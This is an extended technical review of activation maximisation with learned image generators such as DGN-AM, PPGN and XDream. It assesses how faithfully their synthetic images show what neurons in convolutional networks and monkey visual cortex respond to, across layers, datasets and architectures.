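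A selective image shows what distinguishes a neuron from its neighbours, but it tends to leave out the features they share, even if those features account for most of the activation. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, CaffeNet's most confident labels for two of the "grocery store" neuron's images were "custard apple" and "fig". This isn't necessarily an error, because many photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit. A selective objective would tend to remove the fruit, even though the neuron responds to it.

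### Hidden neurons and the failure on faces

Hidden neurons are a harder test for a generator trained on full photographs. A neuron in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, so the gradient is zero outside it. The search can produce the right pattern inside the patch only by changing an fc6 code that describes the whole image.

Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM with their earlier multifaceted method on example neurons from all eight layers. The earlier method started each search from an average of photographs, chosen from the 1,000 that activated the neuron most, while DGN-AM used no such average. The two methods still produced similar images for many neurons, and the researchers found DGN-AM's colours and textures more realistic. The similarity is some evidence of faithfulness, because the methods use very different priors. But the researchers compared the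 images by eye, and they do not report how often the methods produced similar ones.

The target network in this comparison had CaffeNet's architecture but used weights from Yosinski and colleagues. These weights may have differed from the encoder's, in which case the test already included a small amount of transfer.

The clear exception was the faces of people and other animals, which DGN-AM drew badly for several neurons in layers 4 to 6. The cause is uncertain. In the PPGN paper, Nguyen and colleagues report poor images of "people" and "giraffe" generated from captions, and point out that neither is a category in the generator's training set. That might explain the human faces, but it is less likely to explain the animal faces, because ImageNet has many images of dogs and cats. Another possibility is that small errors, such as a slightly misplaced eye, spoil a face more than they would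 spoil most objects.

Whatever the cause, if the generator can't draw a good face, someone who sees only its images may not realise that the neuron responds to faces. Here, comparison with another method revealed the problem.

### Blended objects in fc6 and fc7

The multifaceted images also show how preferred inputs change with depth. Nguyen and colleagues saw no distinct image types for neurons in the first two layers. From the third layer on, a neuron's images differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers they differed in the number and kind of objects.

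In fc6 and fc7, a single generated image often combines unrelated things. The image for one neuron showed a yellow dog with a bathtub, and the image for another, in fc6, looked like a turtle wearing goggles. The photographs that activated this fc6 neuron included bells, human faces and trucks, although the 15 that activated it most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, which seem to share an underwater theme. Starting the synthesis from averages of faces or vehicles still produced much the same turtle.

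The researchers considered several explanations. Their grouping of the photographs may have been too coarse. The neuron may represent an abstract concept, or be one part of a code spread over many neurons, with no simple meaning of its own. It may also just respond to curved, goggle-shaped outlines. To decide between these explanations, they used two methods for finding the pixels responsible for an activation, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation. The deconvolution results were too noisy to help. Relevance propagation highlighted the outlines of divers and turtles, but also those of a bell, human heads and car wheels, and the researchers did not settle on an explanation.

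DGN-AM also produces blends in these two layers, both in CaffeNet and in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. The blends probably don't come only from the generator, because the multifaceted method produces them without one. They could come from maximisation, which both methods use. Suppose turtle features add 4 to a neuron's activation and diver features add 3. An image that combines them gives 7, more than a photograph of either alone, so the search will favour the blend even if no photograph contains both. A viewer may then wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to the combination.

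### What PPGN added

Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated PPGN on two hidden neurons in AlexNet's conv5 layer, which Yosinski and colleagues had identified as responding to faces and to text. For each neuron they ran ten searches of 200 steps and collected all 2,000 images. They kept those in which the neuron had a softmax share of at least 0.97 among the neurons that cover the same position, and displayed a random 400 of them.

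The face neuron's images included people at various angles, with and without hats, as well as dogs and masks. Some showed houses whose windows resembled eye sockets, so the neuron may also respond wrongly to such houses in real photographs, which could be tested. PPGN's generator was trained in nearly the same way as DGN-AM's and produced recognisable faces, so DGN-AM's failure to do so may be partly due to its search. This is weak evidence, because PPGN used a newly trained generator and a different objective.

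Nguyen and colleagues describe the variety as a substantial improvement on earlier methods, but for hidden neurons they judged it by eye and showed only these two. They measured variety only for output categories. In 829 of the 1,000 categories, PPGN's images were more varied than the photographs in ImageNet's least varied category, which is an easy standard to meet.

A larger test with human participants gave less favourable results for the hidden layers. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) used PPGN's public code to make 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet neurons. Five or six people looked at each set and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. A shared colour, shape or texture counted as "no". Where at least 80% said "yes", the researchers compared the names people gave with the category of the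 photograph that activated the neuron most.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" | Names matching the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The output neurons are the easiest to judge, because training tied each of them to a category. People saw no common object in more than a quarter of their answers, but when they did see one, they almost always named the right kind of thing. The low figures for hidden neurons are harder to interpret. If a conv5 neuron responds to a texture, "no common object" is the correct answer, and the same may be true of an fc6 neuron that responds to an odd mixture. The match for conv5 is also based on only about 11 neurons.

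A hidden neuron may not reliably detect an object even when the images show that object clearly. Gale and colleagues studied an fc6 neuron for which 59 of the 60 most activating photographs showed monarch butterflies. However, they tested 1,241 monarch photographs, and 72 of them produced no activation at all. Activation maximisation could produce a perfect monarch for such a neuron and still give a poor idea of how the neuron responds to most monarch photographs.

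## Networks trained on other images and tasks

The DGN-AM generator learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs, most of which show a single object, from their CaffeNet features. If a network with the same architecture learns to recognise something else, its neurons respond to different things, which the generator may be unable to generate. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises places and on one that recognises human actions.

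### Scene categories

The places network was an AlexNet trained to sort the 2.5 million photographs of the MIT Places collection into 205 types of scene, which it did with 50.1% accuracy. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had already compared such a network with one trained on ImageNet. They ran about 200,000 images, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, through both networks and found the 100 images that activated each layer most. In the second layer, object photographs made up 55% of these images for the ImageNet network and 47% for the scene network. In fc7, they made up 78% and 24%. Changing the training images therefore leaves the early layers much the same but alters the later ones considerably.

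Nguyen and colleagues used the same generator to search for images that activate the scene network's output neurons, and judged that the method transferred well. The images included ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas. These scenes are less new to the generator than the change of dataset suggests, because ImageNet has categories such as "prison", "restaurant" and "grocery store".

Scene neurons also seem to depend heavily on objects. Zhou and colleagues took photographs that the scene network classified correctly and removed one object at a time, always the one that mattered least to the score, until the classification failed. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, the bookcase in 96% of bookstores and the paintings in 81% of art galleries. If a few objects account for so much of the score, a generator that can draw those objects may do well even if it has had little training in arranging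 a whole room.

*Places* (2016) later applied DGN-AM to a newer AlexNet with 365 scene categories. It shows images for 50 of them, including buses on a road for "bus station" and tents among trees for "campsite". The paper adds in brackets that its other networks for these categories, which included GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG (another deep convolutional design), gave similar results. This implies that the generator worked with new data and a new architecture at once, but the paper shows no images from those networks.

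In the PPGN paper, Nguyen and colleagues used the 205-category network and obtained realistic images for "alley" and "hotel room", neither of which is an ImageNet category. They got these results even though PPGN's learned prior pulls the search towards codes typical of ImageNet, which might have made it do worse than DGN-AM on scenes. They suggest that fc6 features are general enough to cover most natural images.

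All these judgements were made by eye. Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, measured transfer to scenes with BigGAN, another generator trained on ImageNet. BigGAN draws an image from two inputs, an embedding c of 128 numbers that sets the category and a random list z of 140 numbers that varies the picture. The researchers left the generator as it was and searched for an embedding whose images a scene classifier would assign to the chosen category:

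maximise over c: the average over z of log P(scene | G(c, z))

Here P is the probability given by a ResNet-18 trained on the 365 scene categories. Li and colleagues tested 50 random categories. They compared the images from each new embedding with BigGAN images of the ImageNet category that the ResNet-18 most readily classified as that scene. For "hotel room" this category was "quilt", which mostly produced beds with blankets, while the new embedding produced bedrooms with lamps and windows. For "plaza" it was "parking meter", and the new embedding produced squares with buildings and people.

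ResNet-18 classified 49% of the new images as the intended scene, against 17% of the comparison images. The search optimised the new images for a ResNet-18, which explains some of that gain. The Fréchet Inception Distance is better evidence because it uses a separate network to compare generated images with real photographs. It fell from 53.15 to 41.25 (lower means closer to the photographs). The new images were slightly less varied than real ones. Finding five embeddings for a category took at most an hour on one graphics processor, while Li and colleagues estimate that retraining BigGAN would take at least 15 days on eight. A new generator therefore appears unnecessary for scenes.

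### Hidden neurons and human labels

People had already described what many of a scene network's hidden neurons respond to, which allows a comparison that DGN-AM's other tests lack. Zhou and colleagues made about 5,000 copies of each photograph, each with a small patch covered in a different position, and recorded how much a neuron's activation changed. From these changes they estimated the size of the region that mattered to the neuron, and used that size to cut out the relevant parts of the 60 photographs that activated it most. Paid online workers then named the common theme and marked any pictures that did not fit it. For around 60% of the neurons in each layer, at least 75% of the pictures fitted the theme.

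Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM images for fifth-layer neurons with these labelled regions, using five synthetic images per neuron, each from a different random start. They concluded that both methods lead to the same description of each neuron. Some neurons responded to whole objects, such as water towers and fountains, although the network was trained only on scene labels. *Places* reports the same close resemblance for its own AlexNet.

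This is better evidence of faithfulness than a good-looking image, because the labels came from real photographs, independently of the generator. But the researchers compared example neurons by eye with the labels in view, and a label like "fountain" is easy to match. They also do not report how often the methods disagreed. A stricter test would have people name the synthetic images without seeing the labels. This test could also be automated, since *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses a segmentation network, which marks the objects in a picture, to identify the concepts that neurons in a scene classifier match.

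For one neuron, the synthetic images seemed to add information to the human label. Workers had labelled neuron 106 as responding to TV screens, and DGN-AM produced images of screens with people on them. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the neuron also responds to people on television, but the generator was also trained on photographs and may simply tend to put people on screens. Comparing the neuron's activation for real screens with and without people would settle this.

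Interpreting the surroundings of an object requires similar caution. A neuron in the pooled fifth layer can in principle receive input from a square 195 pixels wide, but Zhou and colleagues found that the region that affected such a neuron averaged about 72 pixels wide, roughly a seventh of the area. The generator may therefore fill much of a synthetic image with content that doesn't affect the neuron.

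### Actions and captions

The action network classifies clips from UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 videos of 101 human actions, by scoring each frame separately and averaging the scores. Nguyen and colleagues found the images for its output neurons decent, but less sharp and clear than those for scenes.

The paper offers two possible explanations for the less sharp images. The network is a heavily modified CaffeNet that borrows from another early classifier, so its architecture may differ too much from the encoder's. The content may also be the cause, since UCF-101 shows people doing things while ImageNet mostly shows objects. The architecture and the content changed together, so the test can't show which is responsible. If an unmodified CaffeNet trained on UCF-101 frames produced sharp images, that would point to the architecture. The generator had trouble with faces even on CaffeNet's own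 architecture, which makes the content explanation plausible but doesn't rule out the architecture.

Nguyen and colleagues also synthesised 160-frame videos for a version of the network with an added recurrent part, which combines information across frames. The videos jumped from frame to frame instead of moving smoothly. When the researchers shuffled the frames of a real video, the network's decision hardly changed. The network was therefore largely ignoring the order of frames, which is consistent with the jumps in the synthesised videos.

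Captioning is further from the target network's usual task, image classification. For PPGN, Nguyen and colleagues used a network that describes photographs, and searched for an image to which it would give a chosen caption. The images showed the difference between a red car and a blue one, and between a few oranges and a pile of them, but their overall quality was lower than for single categories. Some were unrecognisable but still scored highly for their captions, so a learned generator does not exclude every fooling image.

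The researchers suggest three causes. A caption has 10 to 15 words, and their gradients may pull the image in different directions. The captioning network may be easy to fool. The combined network is also deep, which may weaken the gradient before it reaches the code.

None of these explains why "people" and "giraffe" came out badly. A missing ImageNet category can't be the whole explanation, because "woman", "tarmac" and "silhouette" are not categories either, and the generator drew them reasonably well. The poor giraffe image may also be partly due to the target network. Its captioning part receives only the output of AlexNet's last layer, and if that layer scores the ImageNet categories, as it usually does, a giraffe is represented there only by a mixture of scores for other categories.

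### Poorly trained and untrained networks

A partly trained network also differs from the encoder. Nguyen and colleagues trained a CaffeNet and visualised its neurons every 10,000 training steps. The images were blurry at first and became clearer as accuracy rose over the first 200,000 steps. Early images for the "swimming trunks" neuron showed people against a blue ocean, and the trunks appeared only after around 300,000 steps.

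They also trained two networks on small parts of ImageNet until the networks had memorised the images, and compared both with a normally trained network. All three were trained for the same number of steps. Validation accuracy is accuracy on photographs held back from training.

| Share of ImageNet | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20.2% | Recognisable, but worse than with all the data |
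| 25% | 100% | 31.5% | Recognisable, but worse than with all the data |
| 100% | 79.5% | 57.4% | Best of the three |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that visual quality partly reflects how well a network generalises, and that the generator isn't too specialised to a well-trained encoder. The recognisable images support the claim about the generator. The link between image quality and accuracy has at least two possible explanations. A network that has memorised a few photographs probably has poorer features, so a faithful method should produce worse images for it. But its features are probably also less like the encoder's, so the generator may work less well for it. Training a separate generator on each network's own features would help to distinguish these explanations.

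Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, studied untrained AlexNets with random weights. In the fifth layer of each network, they found an average of 250 neurons, out of 43,264, that responded significantly more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs or scrambled faces. They then used XDream to find images that strongly activate these neurons. XDream searches the codes of an ImageNet-trained generator by trial and selection instead of by gradients.

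The resulting images looked like faces and activated the neurons more strongly than the face photographs did. A generator trained on ImageNet can thus find strongly activating images even for a network that has not learned from any photographs. The face-like appearance needs a separate check, because a generator trained on photographs might produce face-like images for other reasons.

Baek and colleagues provide such a check with a method that uses no generator. They showed the network 2,500 bright and dark blobs at random positions, added the blobs together in proportion to the neuron's response, and refined the sum over 100 rounds. This also produced face-like patterns. With both methods, the images for face neurons matched photographs of faces more closely, pixel by pixel, than the images for neurons that preferred other objects. However, the comparison used the same 200 photographs that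 were used to select the face neurons, which makes the match less surprising. The blob method can also confirm only a coarse arrangement of light and dark, so any finer detail in the XDream faces could still come from the generator.

### Images far from ImageNet

The scene, action and caption networks all work on ordinary photographs or video. Nguyen and colleagues expect the generator to transfer to other datasets of natural images, at least when the target network has the same architecture as the encoder. Their prediction, like this evidence, does not cover medical scans, satellite pictures or microscope slides.

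The method may have trouble there because of its design. CaffeNet learned its fc6 features by classifying ImageNet images, so those features may not register a faint shadow on a lung. The generator was also never trained on scans, so it has not learned what such a shadow looks like. The search could then fail as it did in the three-pixel example, returning a clean image that produces a fairly high activation but lacks the decisive feature.

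A simple test could reveal this before anyone relies on the images. Researchers could pass real scans through the encoder and generator, then compare the target neuron's activation for each scan with its activation for the reconstruction. If the activation dropped sharply, the reconstruction would have lost something the neuron responds to, and researchers would probably need to train a new generator. They could then use the target network, cut off at a suitable layer, as the encoder. Training the generator would require a large collection of scans but no further labels.

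## Networks of other architectures

Changing the training images does little harm to the pictures when the target network keeps CaffeNet's design. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues also tried changing the architecture while keeping ImageNet as the training set. They replaced CaffeNet with GoogLeNet and with the 50-layer ResNet, but still used the generator that inverts CaffeNet's fc6 features.

### The 2016 test

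The images looked best when the target was CaffeNet itself, and their quality tended to fall as the target's design became less like CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues, who consider GoogLeNet more similar to CaffeNet than ResNet is, based their phrase "somewhat well" on this finding. They showed images for the three networks in a single figure, but did not report ratings from other viewers or a comparison of activations.

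Low accuracy probably doesn't explain the worse images. In tests on networks with CaffeNet's design, better-trained networks gave better images, but here the two more accurate networks gave the worse ones.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the target network may be too different from the encoder, whose features determined which details the generator learned to produce.

Their alternative explanation is depth. The gradient has to travel back through every layer between the neuron and the image, and it may deteriorate on the way. This could mean that the gradient becomes very small, or that its direction becomes erratic. A small gradient is fairly easy to correct. In DGN-AM, one step changes the code by

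η · (g − λ · y/‖y‖)

where g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the code y. Suppose that g points in the right direction but is ten times too small. Multiplying the step size η by ten and dividing the penalty weight λ by ten gives exactly the step that the search would otherwise have taken. But if the direction of g changes sharply from one code to the next, no choice of η and λ will restore it.

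In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings by trying random combinations, and they don't report whether they repeated this for GoogLeNet and ResNet. Poorly chosen settings, which they warn about in their survey, are therefore another possible cause.

One figure can't show which explanation is right, because the networks become both deeper and less like CaffeNet in design from CaffeNet (8 layers) to GoogLeNet (22) to this ResNet (50). Testing a shallow network with an unfamiliar design would help to separate the two explanations, as would testing a deep network trained to reproduce CaffeNet's features. The ResNet images may also look odd because ResNet's neurons respond most strongly to odder images, in which case the method would have worked correctly.

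The decline may not be general, either. As mentioned earlier, *Places* reports similar results across several designs, though it shows images only for AlexNet.

### XDream's search without gradients

A neuroscientist who records from a brain cell can't calculate a gradient, because nobody knows the weights of the connections leading to it. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated a search that needs only the neuron's response to each image. The method had already produced images that strongly activated neurons in monkeys, but such recordings take a lot of time, so they used neurons in artificial networks as stand-ins. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* also used artificial neurons to tune a search before recording from the brain.

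By default, XDream uses the same fc6 generator as DGN-AM. It replaces the gradient with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a small population of codes, favours the better ones and varies them at random. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes one generation as follows.

1. The generator turns 20 codes into 20 images. The first 20 codes are random.
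2. The target network processes the images, and the algorithm records the chosen neuron's activation for each.
3. The algorithm gives every code a weight that grows with its activation.
4. To make a new code, it draws two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and takes half of the elements from each.
5. It adds a small random change to half of the new code's elements.

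It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has 20 new codes. The weight in step 3 is

wᵢ = exp(s · (aᵢ − a_min) / σ)

where aᵢ is the activation for image i, a_min is the lowest activation in the generation, σ is the standard deviation of the activations, and s sets how strongly the algorithm favours the best codes. With the default s = 2, an image whose activation is one standard deviation above another's is about 7.4 times as likely to supply a parent.

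A run lasts 500 generations, or 10,000 images. According to Xiao and Kreiman, typical recording experiments use between 100 and 10,000 images, so a laboratory could show this many to an animal.

They chose the default settings by maximising the activation of 12 output neurons from four networks. When they varied the settings on 40 other neurons, performance changed little over a wide range and collapsed only in extreme cases, such as a population of one or no random changes. The results below are therefore unlikely to depend on settings that happen to suit CaffeNet.

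The first example is CaffeNet's output neuron for goldfish. The best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs gave an activation of 30.67, and the best of all 1,431,167 gave 40.55. XDream's image reached 72.42, a relative activation of about 1.79. The activation levelled off after roughly 300 generations.

### Results across layers and architectures

Xiao and Kreiman ran the search in seven networks. In each network, they used 100 neurons from each of four layers (early, middle, late and output). Two of the networks were CaffeNet and PlacesCNN, which has the same design as CaffeNet but was trained to classify scenes. Two others were ResNets with 152 and 269 layers. The remaining three were Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, which are successors of GoogLeNet, and Inception-ResNet-v2, which adds skip connections to the Inception design.

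XDream generally produced super stimuli in 26 of the 28 layers. In the other two, the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, its images were not significantly better even than the best of 10,000 random photographs (p = 0.2 and p = 0.09). The evidence was weaker in the early layer of Inception-v4 (p = 0.01) than in the other successful layers. For most layers, including the output layers of all the deep networks, p was below 10⁻⁹. These tests compare the 100 neurons of a layer as a group, so a layer can pass even if XDream fails for some of its neurons.

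All three weak results come from early layers of Inception networks, and the cause is uncertain. Early neurons respond to small patterns, and a large set of photographs is more likely to contain a nearly ideal small pattern than a nearly ideal object, which would make the photographs harder to beat. But XDream did beat them in CaffeNet's second layer, so the generator may also be poor at drawing some of the patterns that neurons in these Inception layers respond to.

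Relative activation was higher in the late layers of every network than in its early and output layers. The generator learned to invert one of these late layers, CaffeNet's fc6. That doesn't seem to explain the higher activation of fc6 neurons, because Xiao and Kreiman found the same advantage with generators that invert other layers, from conv4 to fc8.

PlacesCNN's neurons also had super stimuli in all four layers, so activation measurements as well as visual evidence support transfer to scenes. However, the reference set was ImageNet for this network too, and a photograph from Places might well activate a "ballroom" neuron more than any ImageNet photograph does. Using the network's own training images as the reference would be a stricter test.

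### Other generators and noisy neurons

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a generator for each of CaffeNet's eight layers. Xiao and Kreiman tried all eight in XDream, along with a version that changes the pixels directly. They tested these methods on three CaffeNet layers and on the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2.

Generators for conv4 and later layers mostly worked about equally well, although the fc8 generator did somewhat worse than its neighbours. Generators for the first three layers reached lower activations. Changing pixels directly worked poorly, except for conv2 neurons, which respond to patterns simple enough for almost any search to find.

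Generators for convolutional layers can achieve activations as high as generators for fully connected layers. This differs from the ranking by appearance in the 2016 paper, where the fc6 generator produced coherent objects and the conv5 generator produced repeated fragments. If fragments activate a neuron as strongly as a whole object does, we can infer little from a high activation about how the picture looks.

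Xiao and Kreiman also trained an fc6-type generator on the Places collection, using a classifier that had learned from scenes. Its images activated neurons in both CaffeNet and PlacesCNN about as strongly as those from the ImageNet version, which had learned from objects.

They suggest that the generator transfers broadly because convolutional networks tend to develop similar features, even when their designs differ. Codes based on CaffeNet's features may therefore suit the other networks too, so that activation changes smoothly as the code changes. All seven targets were convolutional, and this hypothesis is not a reason to expect the same success with vision transformers, for which later researchers have used diffusion models as priors.

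XDream's usefulness also depends on whether the generator can produce the images a neuron prefers. Xiao and Kreiman chose several kinds of target picture, including rendered objects, a synthetic texture and works of art. XDream searched for each one, guided only by a number for how far each trial image was from the target, and found a rough likeness within 10,000 images.

In a related test, Xiao and Kreiman built artificial neurons with a known preference, such as horizontal stripes in the centre and vertical stripes around them. XDream's images showed the correct pattern. This check on faithfulness isn't possible for ordinary neurons, because their preferences aren't known in advance. But the artificial neurons' preferences were simple, so the test gives little evidence about how faithful the images would be for a ResNet neuron that responds to a particular combination of parts.

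A real neuron's response to the same image varies. To imitate this, Xiao and Kreiman replaced the activation with a random count of spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons fire. The count averaged about 20 for a good photograph. They tested four CaffeNet layers and the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2. XDream still beat the best of 10,000 random photographs in every layer except CaffeNet's output layer, but conv4 and fc6 were the only layers where it usually found super stimuli. When they lowered the average to 5 spikes, about half of the neurons still had super stimuli, except in CaffeNet's output layer.

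Later work has kept this generator for gradient-free searches. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses the fc7 version with another evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, which uses the results of earlier trials to adjust the directions in which it varies the code. The paper avoids newer, more photorealistic generators on the grounds that they may add complex detail that neurons in early and middle layers are unlikely to encode.

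### Visual quality and activation

Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator did worse on deeper networks, but Xiao and Kreiman found that it worked on nearly all of them. The two experiments differed in their targets and in other ways.

| | DGN-AM test (2016) | XDream (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | fc6 of CaffeNet | fc6 of CaffeNet |
| Search | Gradient | Genetic algorithm |
| Deeper targets | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 | Two ResNets, three Inception networks |
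| Search settings chosen for | Visual quality | Activation |
| Outcome | Visual quality, judged by eye | Relative activation |
| Result on the deeper targets | Worse than on CaffeNet | Super stimuli in 18 of 20 layers |

The results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. The ResNet images may have been super stimuli, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't report whether they were. Xiao and Kreiman didn't rate how natural their images looked. In one of their examples, the ImageNet photograph that most activates CaffeNet's output neuron for loudspeakers shows a loudspeaker. XDream's image for that neuron has features reminiscent of loudspeakers but, as Xiao and Kreiman acknowledge, doesn't show a realistic object. The generator learned to invert CaffeNet's features, and the image was still unrealistic, so XDream's success on ResNet isn't evidence that its images look good there.

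A loss of activation on the deeper networks might also not show up in XDream's results. As in the three-pixel example, a super stimulus can fall well short of a neuron's maximum, which is unknown for real neurons. The generator could therefore work much less well for ResNet neurons than for CaffeNet neurons and still produce super stimuli for both. Comparing relative activations between networks doesn't solve this, because relative activation also depends on how close the best photograph comes to each neuron's maximum.

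Some evidence suggests that XDream often stops below the highest activation its generator can produce. In CaffeNet's later layers, Xiao and Kreiman obtained higher final activations when they started the search from the 20 photographs that activated the neuron most. The gain was larger in deeper layers, perhaps because neurons there are more selective and harder to activate strongly from a random start. Different random starts, by contrast, changed the final activation by less than about 10%. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that a run has found the maximum.

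### What XDream implies about weak gradients

XDream found strongly activating images for networks with as many as 269 layers without backpropagating gradients through them, so the generator has codes for such images even when the target network is very deep. If DGN-AM's images for ResNet-50 had low activations, the generator's limits would probably not be the only reason.

XDream's success doesn't show that weak gradients caused the poor ResNet images. XDream searches without gradients, but it was never compared with a gradient search on the same deep neurons, which might have succeeded too. XDream also didn't produce the realistic images that were missing in 2016.

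Another of Xiao and Kreiman's results counts slightly against the gradient explanation. They compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate the gradient from trial images. The simpler one changes the code a little in random directions, compares the activations on opposite sides, and moves towards the higher ones. Without noise, both methods did significantly better than the genetic algorithm on the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2 and on CaffeNet's fc6 and output layers. So even in a very deep network, the gradient in the space of codes was useful for finding higher activations.

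However, these methods compare codes some distance apart, which averages out small bumps. DGN-AM uses the gradient, which is the slope at a single point and could be erratic even where the broader trend is clear.

A direct test would run both searches on the same ResNet-50 neurons with the same generator, after tuning the settings of each. If the gradient search reached much lower activations, the gradient would be a likely cause of the poor images. If it reached the same or higher activations and the images still looked poor, the cause would have to be the generator or what the neurons respond to most strongly.

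### A dog-trained generator for VGG-16

In 2017, Despraz, Gomez and colleagues, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Deep Neural Networks Representations*, applied the general idea to VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. They developed their method in parallel with DGN-AM and did not use its generator. Their search maximises

aᵢ − λ · Σ aⱼ − R

where aᵢ is the activation of the chosen output neuron, the sum covers all the other output neurons, and R is a penalty that depends on the generator. They set negative activations to zero, because the search could otherwise improve its score by driving the other neurons further and further below zero.

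The experiments used two generators. One started with random weights, and the search adjusted those weights together with the code, about 5.2 million values in all. The other came from an autoencoder trained to remove noise from ImageNet photographs of dogs. Its weights stayed fixed, so the search adjusted only the 3,200 values of the code.

Despraz and colleagues used both generators to make images for all 1,000 categories and judged them by eye. With the untrained generator, most images had recognisable features, but the colours were unrealistic and the same pattern often filled the whole frame. The dog-trained generator gave more natural colours and more structure, but its images were blurry, which the researchers attribute to training on squared pixel error. Dosovitskiy and Brox's extra losses address this problem. Despraz and colleagues also compared their images for mosque, candle,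 leaf beetle and lawn mower with those of DGN-AM, and found similar features but less detail in their own.

A generator can therefore produce interpretable images for VGG-16 without having learned from any classifier's features. But the generator, the objective and the target all differ from those of the 2016 test, so this result doesn't test the CaffeNet-based generator on a new architecture. Any of these differences could explain the lower quality.

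Using two generators helps with interpretation. The images for "crib" and "cradle" contained babies, and those for "harmonica" contained arms and fingers, which the generator trained on dogs is unlikely to have added on its own. Despraz and colleagues also report dogs' faces in the images for "muzzle", but a generator trained only on dogs might produce those anyway. The untrained generator's images are better evidence in this case, although such biases appeared less clearly in them.

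### Retraining the generator for a new target

No published activation maximisation experiment appears to have followed up the 2016 test by training a new generator on ResNet's own features to see whether the images improve. In the closest work, *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained new generators to invert AlexNet, VGG-16 and a variant of ResNet. They measured how well the generators reconstructed photographs and did not search for preferred images.

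In their main comparison, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues kept each network's design fixed and changed its training. They found that robust networks, which are trained on photographs altered slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error, are easier to invert than ordinary ones. They measured the similarity between original and reconstruction in decibels, where higher is better. For AlexNet, with image, feature and adversarial losses, similarity rose from 15.1 to 17.2 dB, although a measure meant to match human perception became slightly worse. For VGG-16, with only image and feature losses, similarity rose from 18.4 to 21.1 dB, and the perceptual measure improved too.

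We can't use these scores to rank the designs, because the generator for VGG-16 received about 100,000 numbers per image and the one for AlexNet about 9,000, and the losses also differed. The experiment does show that two networks with the same design can differ in how well a purpose-built generator inverts them. Retraining the generator for every target would therefore not guarantee a fair comparison. If ResNet's own generator still gave worse images than CaffeNet's, the reason might be that ResNet's features are harder to invert.

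A more informative experiment would train one generator on CaffeNet and another on ResNet-50, with the same losses and code length, and use each to visualise both networks. If each network's images looked better with its own generator, distance from the encoder would be the likely cause of the decline in 2016. If ResNet-50's images looked poor with both generators, the network's depth or what its neurons actually respond to would be a more plausible cause.

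The effort of training a generator, which led Nguyen and colleagues to reuse one, may be less of an obstacle now. In *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) connected a 50-layer ResNet to existing generators, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, by training only a linear map from the features in a hidden layer of the ResNet to those in a hidden layer of the generator. The combination quickly reconstructs images from the ResNet's features. An activation search could in principle use such a map, with the ResNet's features as the code, but Herdt and colleagues used it only for reconstruction.

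## The same neurons seen through two generators

The networks on which Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream were all convolutional, like the generator's encoder. Neurons in a monkey's brain are less similar to that encoder. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) ran the first XDream searches on living neurons, using the same CaffeNet-based generator. Later experiments also used a second generator to search for monkey neurons' preferred images, which helps to show how much the result depends on the generator.

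### The first searches on monkey neurons

Ponce and colleagues recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques. This area is a late stage of visual processing, where many neurons respond to complex shapes such as faces. Some electrodes picked up a single neuron and others a small cluster.

Each monkey looked at a fixed point while images appeared for a tenth of a second each. The researchers counted the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared and subtracted the background rate. They began with 40 grey textures. In every generation, the genetic algorithm kept the ten best codes and bred 30 new ones. A session lasted one to three hours, with up to 250 generations. The researchers showed reference pictures throughout to check whether the neuron's general responsiveness was changing.

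In 45 of 46 searches, the response to the synthetic images rose significantly, while the response to the reference pictures mostly stayed level or fell slightly. The highest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the highest response to a reference picture in 25 searches, and it was higher in 24 of them. This is an easier standard than the one Xiao and Kreiman used for artificial neurons, because the reference sets described in the paper contain 108 or 2,550 pictures, whereas theirs contained more than 1.4 million.

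Two further tests checked how faithfully the synthetic images show what neurons prefer. The first used primary visual cortex (V1), the earliest stage of visual processing in the cortex, where neurons respond to edges at particular angles. The researchers measured each neuron's preferred angles with striped patterns and compared them with the angles in the part of the synthetic image that fell within its receptive field. The average correlation was 0.59, against 0.01 for shuffled data. The generator therefore produced the right edges for neurons whose preferences were known independently, though the test involved only six searches in one monkey.

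For the second test, the researchers searched a large photograph collection for pictures whose AlexNet fc6 features were close to, moderately distant from or very distant from those of a neuron's synthetic image. The inferotemporal neurons responded most to the close pictures and least to the very distant ones. This suggests that the synthetic images had captured features the neurons also respond to in real photographs, although the neurons responded even more strongly to the synthetic images.

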